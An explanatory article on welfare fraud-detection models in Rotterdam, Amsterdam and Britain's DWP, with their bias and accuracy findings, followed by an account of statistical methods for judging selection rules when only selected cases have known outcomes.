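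To see how the model used its inputs, Lighthouse Reports made copies of the training data that differed in only one characteristic. In one copy, for example, everyone was a woman, and in another everyone was a man. It then counted how many people in each copy scored above the cutoff for the top tenth of the original data. The women did so 1.25 times as often as the men, and people with poor Dutch did so 2.22 times as often as people with good Dutch.

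For parents, most of the difference came from characteristics other than having children. Parents were over-represented in the top tenth of scores in the real data by a factor of almost 1.7, but changing everyone in the data to a parent of one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Several characteristics together had a large effect, and the profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to get a high score as that of a single Dutch man.

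These tests show that the model scored people differently because of such characteristics, but not that the higher scores were wrong. The city did not release the labels, so the journalists could not check whether women with high scores had broken the rules as often as men with high scores. The evidence of unequal selection is strong, and the city's own evaluation suggests that the model also predicted poorly. It is unknown whether the model favoured easy cases, because checking this would require data on the size of each breach and the work needed to prove it.

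### The auditors and the city's reply

The Rotterdam Court of Audit had already warned that using fluency in Dutch as an input could lead to unwanted discrimination. According to the joint story with WIRED, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, external auditors also found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The city paused the model after these findings. The model's developers had written a script to check whether some groups were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

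Rotterdam accepted the journalists' main findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. It had changed the model's inputs four times before withdrawing it, and acknowledged that no such model could be completely free of bias. It also argued that finding a change in someone's circumstances early saves that person from a larger debt later. This is a good reason to check claims, but if the city's evaluation was right, the same number of random checks would have found about two-thirds as many breaches without singling out people with poor Dutch.

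### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam hoped to avoid these problems with its own model, Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants but reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than caseworkers. The model scored each new welfare application using 15 inputs, which did not explicitly include gender or ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

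The target label was "investigation-worthy", and the training cases again came from past investigations. The city admitted that its labelling was open to interpretation, so the model may partly reflect what earlier staff found suspicious.

The city had to decide what it meant by fairness, and different measures gave different answers for its original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
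|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

A flag was more often wrong for a Dutch applicant, but non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged because the model flagged so many more of them. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is the product of two others:

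share of all applicants wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong.

For non-Dutch applicants this is 53.04% × 33.33%, or 17.68%. To lower it to the 13.70% for Dutch applicants without making the flags more accurate, the city would have had to flag only 41.1% of non-Dutch applicants.

The city's chosen measure is also practical, because an agency can calculate it from the results for flagged applicants and the total number of applications, so selective labels are not a problem. The bottom row of the table is harder to calculate because it requires knowing how many unflagged applicants were not worth investigating.

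### Reweighting the training data

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

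To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. For non-Western applicants, it gave less weight to cases worth investigating and more weight to the others. It did the opposite for Western applicants.

Suppose the label applies to 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 45 of 100 Western ones. If each labelled non-Western case is given a weight of 0.875 and each unlabelled one a weight of 1.1875, the weighted number with the label falls to 52.5 out of 100. Weights of about 1.167 for labelled Western cases and 0.864 for unlabelled ones raise the Western number to 52.5 as well. The model is then trained on weighted data in which nationality has no overall connection with the label.

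On the same test applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew considerably. The share of applicants wrongly flagged is the share flagged multiplied by the share of those flags that were wrong, so it can be equal across groups even when both of those shares differ. Before reweighting, the model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting widened that gap.

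### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model to check all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The number of investigations mostly rose, but each was about as likely to find something as under the caseworkers' screening. The additional investigations would find more valid cases in total, but the city had wanted fewer investigations and a higher hit rate. It announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot.

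The comparison with caseworkers is weaker than it could have been. The model replaced their screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker results from the same months. Randomly assigning half of the applications to each method would have been a much better test.

The cutoff was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. If 7% was also the true share, and exactly half of the training cases had the label, a person with a score of 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of being investigation-worthy. The Kent solvability score overstated the chance of detection for a similar reason. Rotterdam's training data had this problem too, but it mattered less because the city investigated the people at the top of its ranking.

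A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of investigations, but it would not explain why the bias reversed. The applicant population may have changed since the earlier test, and statistical tests could help establish whether it did. Investigators may also have judged live cases differently, or three months may have been too short for a reliable comparison between groups. Lighthouse Reports considers it difficult to attribute the decline in performance to any one cause.

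The city ran the analyses itself because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. It could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, but the broad findings did not change. They are mainly evidence of poor prediction, since the group most often wrongly flagged depended on which applications the city examined. As in Rotterdam, they provide little evidence about easy cases.

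### Britain's model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first regular payment, and they repay it later. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had moved applications for advances online, and in March 2020 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found an estimated 100,000 fraudulent claims in about 18 months, worth £98 million to £147 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). DWP responded with several new controls, including a model that has scored requests for advances since 2021.

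DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official record of the model, describes the target label only as past outcomes of advances. DWP withheld details of the training cases because it believes they could help fraudsters. That concern is reasonable for the model's inputs, but without details of the training cases, outsiders can't check whether the data overrepresents people staff already suspected.

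DWP measures success mainly by comparing flagged requests with a random sample. In 2024–25, its staff refused flagged requests 2.9 times as often as those in the sample, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment with the same title as the record. The staff don't see a risk score or know whether the model chose the case, so they can't simply defer to it. This is better evidence of success than either Dutch city had.

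The sample combined random high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If DWP took equal numbers of each and pooled them without weighting, the sample's refusal rate would be the average of the two groups' rates. The high-risk rate can't be more than twice that average, so a ratio of 2.9 would be impossible. DWP presumably drew the same fraction of each group or weighted the results.

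The assessment gives this ratio but not the refusal rates, so a reader can't tell how many honest people the model inconveniences. About 97% of flagged requests would be legitimate if staff refused 1% of requests in the random sample, compared with only 42% if they refused 20%.

The direct savings were small. Trendall reports that over three years staff refused about 7,000 requests flagged by the model, saving less than £5 million. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. DWP's estimate of fraud and error in advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25. But Sir Peter Schofield, then its most senior official, said the wider controls had indirectly prevented much more fraud than the model had stopped directly.

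The two ranges overlap, so the true fall could be large or small. According to a summary of his letter in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), Schofield also said DWP had no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the share of fraudulent requests. The model's random check sample could give a rough estimate of that share, but it would miss fraud that staff failed to recognise. All these figures predate the effectiveness assessment discussed in DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which DWP sent to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that July.

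### DWP's fairness figures

DWP compared how often the model referred different groups to staff and how often those referrals led to a refusal. In the table, a value of 1 means the same chance as the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that a referral led to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
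| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model's worst figures are for older claimants. It referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but its referrals of the older group were right little more than half as often. The extreme figure of 49.24 comes from an unusual group that made up only 0.1% of the data.

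DWP treats a result as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below it. By this test the model did well for couples, because it referred them less often and staff refused them less often. But the low refusal rate could equally mean that the model referred too many couples. If staff refused 10% of referred single claimants, they would refuse only 2.4% of referred couples, so almost every referred couple would have been checked unnecessarily. The figures for people who reported an illness raise a similar doubt.

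Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to be correct as referrals of UK nationals, which suggests that a high score meant much the same for both groups. By Amsterdam's measure, however, non-UK nationals were about 2.3 times as likely to be wrongly referred, provided that no more than half of all referrals ended in refusal. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the aim is equally accurate referrals or an equal burden on honest claimants.

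These comparisons use average refusal rates. Two groups can have different averages even if the model applies the same standard to both, because one group may include a larger share of obvious frauds. To check for this, an auditor would need the refusal rates of people whose scores were just above the cutoff.

DWP concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination. It accepted that for some age groups the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect", and promised to retrain it. It also pointed out that staff make every decision, and that legitimate claimants flagged by the model typically received their money only one day later. IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, reports that DWP showed it confidential information confirming that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. Other inputs could still be linked to nationality, as Rotterdam's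 language variables were to ethnic background.

Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP tested. It could not test race, sex or the other characteristics because too few flagged claimants had answered its voluntary equality questions. Trendall quotes evidence to the Public Accounts Committee in which Amnesty International argued that DWP may have created systems that nobody can test for discrimination.

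The available evidence therefore shows unequal referral rates and poor prediction for older claimants. There is less evidence on whether the model selects easy cases. The average advance was only about £570, so a bias towards small sums would matter less here than in tax audits, but the model could still be biased towards crude frauds that staff can easily recognise.

### Targeted Case Review

A far larger DWP programme, Targeted Case Review, checks existing Universal Credit claims. The UC Programme Board's *Targeted Case Review* (2022), an internal paper from the programme's first months, put overpayments at 14.7% of Universal Credit spending, or £5.9 billion a year. DWP says the reviews are not fraud investigations. In March 2025 the programme's target was 5,930 full-time reviewers, some employed by a contractor.

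According to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), 21% of reviews find an error. The last column of the table below gives the estimated saving divided by the number of incorrect claims.

| Financial year | Reviews | Incorrect claims | Share incorrect | Estimated saving | Saving per incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 7,630 | 32% | £37 million | £4,850 |
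| 2023–24 | 202,130 | 48,180 | 24% | £230 million | £4,770 |
| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 187,800 | 20% | £901 million | £4,800 |
| Total | 1,149,940 | 243,600 | 21% | £1,168 million | £4,790 |

Incorrect claims include those on which DWP paid too little, so 21% is not a rate of fraud or overpayment. It also can't be compared directly with the 9.7% rate of fraud and error in Universal Credit for 2024–25, because that rate is a share of spending. Schofield cited the 9.7% figure from the National Audit Office and DWP's accounts.

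The hit rate fell by more than a third as the number of reviews grew 38-fold. This would happen if DWP began with the most suspicious claims and worked down the list. But errors may also have become less common, and thousands of new reviewers may have missed some that experienced staff would have found. The steady saving per incorrect claim gives no sign that reviewers turned to smaller errors to keep their numbers up.

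The savings are partly a forecast. DWP adds the past overpayments it detects to the future ones it thinks it has prevented:

saving = past overpayment detected + weekly reduction × assumed number of weeks.

If a reviewer finds £600 of past overpayments and stops an error of £50 a week, and DWP assumes the error would have lasted another 40 weeks, the saving is £2,600. If the claimant would have reported the change after 20 weeks anyway, the saving would be £1,600. Of the £1,168 million total, £581 million related to the period up to March 2025, and the rest was for payments that DWP would otherwise have made later.

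IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes a DWP spokesperson for the newer claim of £1.7 billion. DWP's 2025 figures can't confirm it because they stop at £1,168 million, but it is plausible, since at the 2024–25 rate DWP would have saved the other £532 million in about seven months. Savings in benefit spending also leave out what DWP pays the reviewers. Schofield first told the Public Accounts Committee that he thought the programme had returned £7 for every £1 spent, then corrected this to say that DWP had initially expected such a return.

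Critics are more concerned about the roughly 906,000 reviews that found nothing wrong. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the programme, draws on interviews with 22 claimants. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* quotes Meers as saying that most people will turn out to have received the correct amount, but must go through weeks of stress to prove it. Claimants have 14 days to provide evidence and can lose their benefit if they don't. DWP's figures do not show whether a missing reply counts as an incorrect claim, as an unanswered letter does in many American tax audits.

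A hit rate of 21% could reflect good or bad selection. DWP's choices are about twice as good as chance if 10% of all claims contain an error, but no better than chance if 21% do. Judging the programme requires the same reviewers to check a random sample of claims to the same standard.

### Trial of a model to select reviews

IBTimes UK reports that DWP is now testing a machine-learning model to help select claims for these reviews. Dame Sarah Healey, DWP's current permanent secretary, said that staff would still make the decisions and that DWP would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. DWP wants to keep some of the selection criteria confidential.

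Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab worry that the new model will learn biases from past data, as they believe earlier DWP tools did. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, an account of internal DWP documents by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, says that DWP's own analyses found disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and illness in the advances model and several pilot models. Those findings justify testing the new model carefully, but they can't show how it will treat people.

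The model's effects will depend heavily on what DWP trains it to predict. If the target is any incorrect claim, frequent small errors may dominate the list, as they can with a tax model trained to predict any correction. If the target is money saved, the training will do little to make the model flag people who receive too little.

DWP already faces pressure to concentrate on overpayments. WiredGov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* reports that DWP told the Public Accounts Committee that cutting overpayments to 2.8% of benefit spending by 2028–29 would be "impressive". The committee wanted a more ambitious target. It found that DWP's work on the causes of fraud and error had focused on claimants' mistakes rather than officials', although officials' errors caused £1.2 billion in underpayments in 2024–25.

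## Judging a selection rule when only selected cases have outcomes

An auditor can deal with selective labels by checking some unselected cases or by making assumptions about them. Checks take staff time and inconvenience innocent people. Assumptions avoid both problems, but the auditor often can't tell from the agency's own records whether they are true.

### A random sample of unselected cases

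Suppose a benefit office investigates 4,000 claims, finds errors in 2,000 and leaves another 100,000 claims alone. An auditor picks 1,000 of those 100,000 by lot, and investigators find errors in 30. The error rate in this random check sample is 3%, so the office missed about 3,000 errors. If p is the sample's error rate and n is its size, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

That gives 1.9% to 4.1%, or roughly 1,900 to 4,100 missed errors. The office's hit rate was 50%, but it found only about 40% of all errors, with a plausible range of 33% to 51%.

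The way the office chose its 4,000 claims doesn't affect this estimate, but the estimate can be wrong if investigators treat the random claims differently from others, so it helps if they can't tell which ones are random. Unanswered letters also add uncertainty. If 10 of the 30 recorded errors were just claimants who never replied, the estimate could be anywhere from 2,000 to 3,000, even before allowing for chance. As with the tax research audits, a random sample also misses errors that investigators fail to recognise.

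Finding no errors in a small random sample is weak evidence that errors are rare. When n random cases contain no errors, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n. If a sample of 300 claims contains no errors, the error rate could still be 1%, which would mean 1,000 missed errors in 100,000 claims.

An auditor can also use the sample to test a new rule, but it may contain few of the claims that the new rule would pick. If the new rule would pick 1,000 of the 100,000 unselected claims, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about 10 of them. The auditor can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling a larger share of the claims on which the old and new rules disagree, then correcting for the claims' unequal chances of being sampled.

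### Weighting cases by their chance of a check

The standard correction uses the same kind of weights as the simulations with tax research audits:

estimated average outcome = (1/N) Σ S·Y/π.

N is the number of cases in the population, and Σ sums over all of them. S is 1 if someone checked the case and 0 otherwise. Y is the true outcome, which could be 1 for an error and 0 for none, or an amount of money. π is the probability that the auditor would check the case. An unchecked case adds nothing to the sum, so its unknown outcome doesn't matter. A checked case with a π of 10% counts ten times. Over repeated draws, S averages π, so each term averages Y and the estimate is correct on average.

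Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, show what happens without the weights. They consider a company that scores all its customer-service cases automatically and pays people to review some of them. The automatic score F is a proxy for the reviewer's verdict Y. In their example, F is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people review every case scoring above 0.5 but only a small share of the rest. If that share is 10%, the results are as follows.

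| | If Y = F | If Y = 1 − F |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plain average of reviewed cases | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Weighted average | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose there are 1,000 cases and Y = F. People review all 500 high-scoring cases, whose outcomes average 0.75, and 50 of the 500 low-scoring cases, whose outcomes average 0.25. The plain average of the reviewed cases is (375 + 12.5) ÷ 550, or about 0.70. Weighting counts each reviewed low-scoring case ten times, because only one in ten was reviewed, and gives the true average of (375 + 125) ÷ 1,000, or 0.50. Reviewing a million cases in the same way would not bring the plain average any closer to 0.50.

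The error can reverse a comparison. Ao and colleagues describe two services with true averages of 0.5 and 0.625. With the same 10% review rate for low scores, the plain averages are about 0.70 for the worse service and 0.32 for the better one.

When every case has a score, an auditor can use it to make the estimate more precise. Ao and colleagues take the average score of all cases and add a weighted estimate of how far the scores are from the truth:

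(1/N) Σ F + (1/N) Σ S(Y − F)/π.

When the scores are good, the correction adds little noise because Y − F is usually small. Bad scores make the estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average. An auditor gets the most precision from a given number of checks by setting π in proportion to the typical size of Y − F, measured by its root mean square. Cases whose scores are typically wrong by 0.3 should be three times as likely to be checked as cases whose scores are typically wrong by 0.1. In simulations, this roughly halved the total cost of reaching a decision compared with checking every kind of case at the same rate.

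As with the AI-selected research audits, both formulas work only if each π is recorded and every kind of case has some chance of being checked. Ao and colleagues recommend a minimum rate within each segment, because a reasonable overall rate can hide a segment that nobody checks. If the minimum is very low, however, one chance draw can dominate the result, because a single error found in a group with a π of 0.1% counts as 1,000 errors.

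### Why a good model can look bad

Selective labels also distort the measures that developers use to judge models. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 patients and a model that gave each patient's exact risk. They then hid some of the outcomes and measured the model's performance on the rest. In the table, AUC means AUC-ROC, the ranking measure described earlier.

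| Cases with known outcomes | AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Mostly cases that are hard to predict | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Mostly cases that are easy to predict | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| All negative cases and half of the positive ones | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| All positive cases and half of the negative ones | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The model was the same in every row. Easy cases are those with a predicted risk close to 0 or 1, so an agency that examines mainly easy cases will overestimate how well its model performs. The last two rows show that AUC can stay correct while the hit rate is badly wrong. Weighting by the known chance of observing each outcome restored the true values in every row.

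Corbin and colleagues then used records from Stanford's hospitals and clinics to train models that predict the results of three common blood tests. To prevent unnecessary tests, they simulated an alert advising doctors not to order a test with a predictable result. If doctors follow the alerts, results exist mainly for patients whose results are hard to predict. This made the models' measured AUC up to 20% lower than its true value. A hospital that relied on the measured AUC might scrap a useful tool.

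Their remedy is to withhold a small share of alerts at random. If the system withholds 5% of them, doctors order those tests as usual, and each result counts 20 times in the evaluation. This method recovered the true AUC in the simulations, though the estimates became noisier as the withheld share shrank.

A fraud or audit model has the opposite pattern, because the agency examines the cases with the highest scores. Cook (2016), in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, simulated 1,000 cases at a time and kept the 500 that a model ranked highest. A model with a true AUC of 0.83 appeared to have an AUC of only 0.72 when tested on the cases kept, because most of the low-risk cases it had correctly ranked at the bottom were missing.

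However, when an unrelated model of the same quality selected the cases, the tested model's AUC appeared to be 0.94. In this simulation, the two models' scores together explained nearly all the variation in risk. Selecting cases on one model's score reduced the variation that the tested model couldn't explain, so the tested model looked better than it was.

Cook's results imply that an agency could wrongly conclude that a new model is much better than its current one. Suppose it tests its current model and an equally good but unrelated new one on the cases that the current model selected. The current model would score about 0.72 and the new one about 0.94, although both would score 0.83 on a random sample. The gap would be smaller or could disappear if the new model used much the same information as the current one.

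Cook also proposes a correction that needs no new checks but assumes that scores and underlying risks follow normal distributions. His simulations met this assumption, though real scores may fit it less well. In the simulations, the correction gave the right answer, 0.83, for a model tested on its own selections. For a model tested on another model's selections, it gave 0.85 when the two models were unrelated and 0.78 when they were partly related.

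Retraining on selected cases can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that change the data they later learn from. In one of its examples, a model has a single adjustable number, and any positive setting leads it to accept only people who turn out well. If the developer retrains on these people alone, the highest allowed setting always appears best, because the training data contain no failures that could correct it.

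### Estimating the chances from old records

An auditor without a random sample might estimate each case's chance of selection from past records and use the estimate in place of π. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* states the two conditions this requires. Among cases with the same recorded characteristics, selection must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have had some chance of being selected and some chance of being passed over.

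The condition about selection and outcomes fails if staff select cases using relevant information that isn't in the database. Suppose 100 claims have identical records. A caseworker interviews the claimants, investigates the 50 who seem evasive, and finds errors in 20 of those 50 claims. If 5 of the other 50 claims contain errors, the true error rate is 25%. Weighting would give 40%, because each investigated claim would count twice, as if the caseworker had chosen at random.

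The other condition fails if staff always pass over a certain kind of case, because there are then no outcomes for that kind of case to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections for selection bias often don't work in this setting, even if the database contains everything staff know. It proposes using the experts' agreement as evidence, so that if many experienced caseworkers would all reject a case, the model's developers can record it as negative without checking it.

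This is sensible when the staff are good judges, as doctors may be when they agree that a patient doesn't need a test. But any mistake the staff share would also enter the training data. For example, if no auditor has examined a new kind of tax evasion because nobody recognises it, the method would label every such return as honest.

### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Differences between staff can provide a natural experiment. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) developed a method called contraction, using bail decisions as their main example. Judges differ in how many defendants they release, and if a court assigns cases almost at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants.

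Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants. A strict judge releases 70 of another 100, and 10 of those 70 fail to appear in court. To test a model, an auditor starts with the lenient judge's 90 and removes the 20 with the highest predicted risk. The remaining 70 were all released, so the auditor knows their outcomes and doesn't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. If 7 of the 70 failed to appear, the model's selections would have led to three fewer failures than the strict judge's, with the same number of people released.

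An auditor can do the same with inspections by starting with the files opened by the inspector who opens the most. The auditor uses the model to remove the least promising of these until the number left matches the number a more selective inspector opened, then compares the number of errors found in each set.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used contraction in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail in New York City. They found that a model choosing whom else to jail among defendants released by the most lenient judges could match the stricter judges' results while jailing fewer additional people. Their best-known figures come from a policy simulation in which a model ranked all defendants. The simulation suggested that failures to appear could fall by up to about 25% with no change in jailing, or that jailing could fall by up to about 42% with no increase in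 failures to appear. It estimated jailed defendants' outcomes from those of similar defendants whom judges had released, so it depends on stronger assumptions than contraction does.

Contraction can't test a rule that would release more people than the most lenient judge did, and its results are noisy if that judge heard few cases. It also tests the judge's decisions combined with the model's. The model might have released some of the 10 people the judge jailed, so the result applies to the model alone only if the model would have jailed all 10.

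Near-random assignment is also harder to find outside courts. A tax office that gives its most experienced auditors the most complicated returns can't use differences between auditors in this way. Liu and colleagues point out that even in bail cases, whether an outcome is known can depend on the defendant's finances as well as the judge's leniency, because the judge may set a sum of money that the defendant has to pay.

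*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and replaces it with a more formal analysis that treats the assignment of cases as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects who gets selected but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The analysis makes the assumptions explicit, but it can't make an unfair assignment of cases random.

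### Giving staff a score at random

An agency can create a better comparison by randomly choosing the cases in which staff see a model's score. A person still makes every decision, so no defendant has to be released at random. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed statistical methods for this kind of experiment and for observational data. In a commentary on their work, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) credits them with clarifying and improving the heuristics that evaluators had used.

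Suppose judges see a risk score in one random group of 1,000 cases but not in another. They release 700 people in each group, and 70 fail to appear in court in the group with scores, compared with 90 in the other. The groups should contain about the same number of people who would fail to appear if released, so the judges must have jailed about 20 more of them in the group with scores. Because the judges jailed 300 people in each group, they also jailed about 20 fewer people who would have appeared in the group with scores. The experiment gives both differences, but not the total number of people in either group who would have failed to appear if released.

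Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their methods to a trial of a bail risk score. The score's recommendations did not make judges' decisions to impose cash bail more accurate. Replacing judges with the score would apparently have led to worse decisions, but that comparison is harder to make because the score might release people whom every judge jailed.

### Bounds when the outcome stays unknown

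When no comparison can provide the answer, an auditor can calculate the highest and lowest values that the data allow. Suppose a caseworker investigates 20 of every 100 claims and finds errors in 8. Anywhere from 0 to 80 of the other claims could also have errors, so the true error rate is between 8% and 88%. This range requires no assumption about how the caseworker chose the claims, but it is too wide to be very useful.

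Now suppose the office assigns claims at random, and another caseworker investigates 70 of every 100 and finds 14 errors. This caseworker's results alone allow a true error rate of 14% to 44%. Both caseworkers receive the same mix of claims, so the true rate must be within both of their ranges, and the auditor can narrow it to between 14% and 44%.

Another assumption can narrow the range. If the thorough caseworker has at least some skill in choosing claims, the error rate should be no higher among the claims left alone than among those investigated. The hit rate on the 70 investigated claims was 20%, so the remaining 30 would contain at most 6 errors, and the range would shrink to between 14% and 20%. The assumption is plausible for honest mistakes that show up on a form, but less so for well-hidden fraud, which could be more common among the claims that looked clean.

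Researchers have extended these ideas from error rates to models. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* cites work that uses the same kind of variation between decision-makers to bound a risk score's performance. In 2026, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gave bounds, for certain error measures, on the best combinations of accuracy and fairness a model could achieve when staff have information that is missing from the database.

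Bounds can be enough to make a decision. If a new rule would find between 500 and 900 errors and the old one found 400, the agency doesn't need the exact number. If the range is 300 to 900, the auditor has shown that no one can tell from the existing records which rule finds more errors, and that new checks would be more useful than another analysis of the old data.

### Hit rates as a test of bias

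Auditors often want to know whether staff select some groups on weaker grounds than others. The outcome test, an idea from the economist Gary Becker, compares the groups' hit rates. If police find drugs in 30% of searched cars with white drivers and 15% of those with black drivers, they seem to be searching black drivers on weaker evidence.

Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) applied this test to car searches on a Maryland motorway in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*. Police found drugs in 34% of searches of black drivers and 32% of searches of white drivers. Although police searched black drivers far out of proportion to their share of traffic, the researchers concluded that the data did not show bias against them relative to white drivers. Police found drugs in only 11% of searches of Hispanic drivers, which did suggest bias.

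As with DWP's refusal rates, the outcome test can mislead because it uses averages, while bias concerns how little evidence officers need before they search. Suppose officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying drugs. In one group, some drivers have a 5% chance and the others 75%. In a second group, some have a 5% chance and the others 50%. Officers search only the high-risk drivers in each group, so their hit rates are 75% and 50%. The test suggests bias against the second group, although officers applied the same rule to everyone. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

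Equal hit rates can also hide bias. Suppose officers now search everyone in the first group, which consists of 50 drivers with a 5% risk and 90 with a 75% risk. They would expect to find drugs on 70 of the 140, a hit rate of 50%. The other group has the same hit rate, but officers have searched 50 low-risk drivers whom they would have left alone if those drivers had been in the other group.

Knowles and colleagues addressed this problem with a model in which drivers know how likely police are to search people like them and adjust their behaviour. If 75% of a certain type of driver carried drugs, police would search that type constantly until carrying drugs was no longer worthwhile. The share of drivers carrying drugs would even out across the types that police search, so the average hit rate would equal the hit rate for the searches least likely to find drugs.

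This may be partly true of drug couriers who watch the police closely. It is much less plausible for tax and benefits, where many errors are accidental. A claimant who misunderstands a rule about savings can't make that mistake less often in response to the chance of an investigation.

### Estimating the threshold itself

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, try to estimate the threshold directly. Their threshold test assumes that an officer sees each driver's risk and searches if it exceeds a threshold that can differ by race and police department. A statistical model then finds the thresholds and risk distributions that best fit both the search and hit rates.

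Search rates help because they indicate how much of a group lies above the threshold, but different thresholds can produce the same search rate and hit rate. Suppose officers search 10% of a group and find drugs in 30% of those searches. They might be searching everyone with more than a 25% chance of carrying drugs, with those drivers' risks all close to 30%. Or they might be searching everyone above 5%, with a few very risky drivers raising the average. The threshold test chooses between such explanations by assuming that risks follow a particular family of distributions and that departments are somewhat similar.

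Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. They found that officers seemed to search black and Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers, and that infra-marginality could make the ordinary outcome test misleading in practice. They checked how sensitive the results were to several of their assumptions, but nobody observes the risks of drivers whom officers didn't search, so the data can't fully confirm the assumed curves.

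Both tests also assume that officers care only about the chance of finding something. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy show in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* that an unbiased decision-maker need not have equal hit rates at the threshold for every group if other considerations can affect decisions. A tax auditor might reasonably open a file with a 10% chance of a $100,000 error but ignore one with a 30% chance of a $500 error. If one group has larger errors, an unprejudiced auditor would examine its members at a lower chance of success.

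Auditing is easier when a trained model selects the cases, because the cutoff is on record. Auditors can compare groups among cases just above the cutoff, as suggested for DWP's model, and add a random sample from just below it. If 20% of the cases near the cutoff contain errors in one group and 8% in the other, the same score indicates a different risk of error in each group. Auditors who know the sums involved can compare money as well as errors. This method avoids guessing at the distribution of risk, but small groups may have too few cases near the cutoff.

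### The cost and ethics of random checks

The ethical difficulty of a random check depends on what happens to the person picked. In the blood-test example, a patient whose alert is withheld gets the test the doctor was going to order. Kent's random sample gave some victims of crime a fuller investigation than the solvability tool recommended. Bail is much harder, since few people would accept releasing a defendant by lot when a judge considers him dangerous. Researchers studying bail therefore use differences between judges or randomise the advice instead of the decision.

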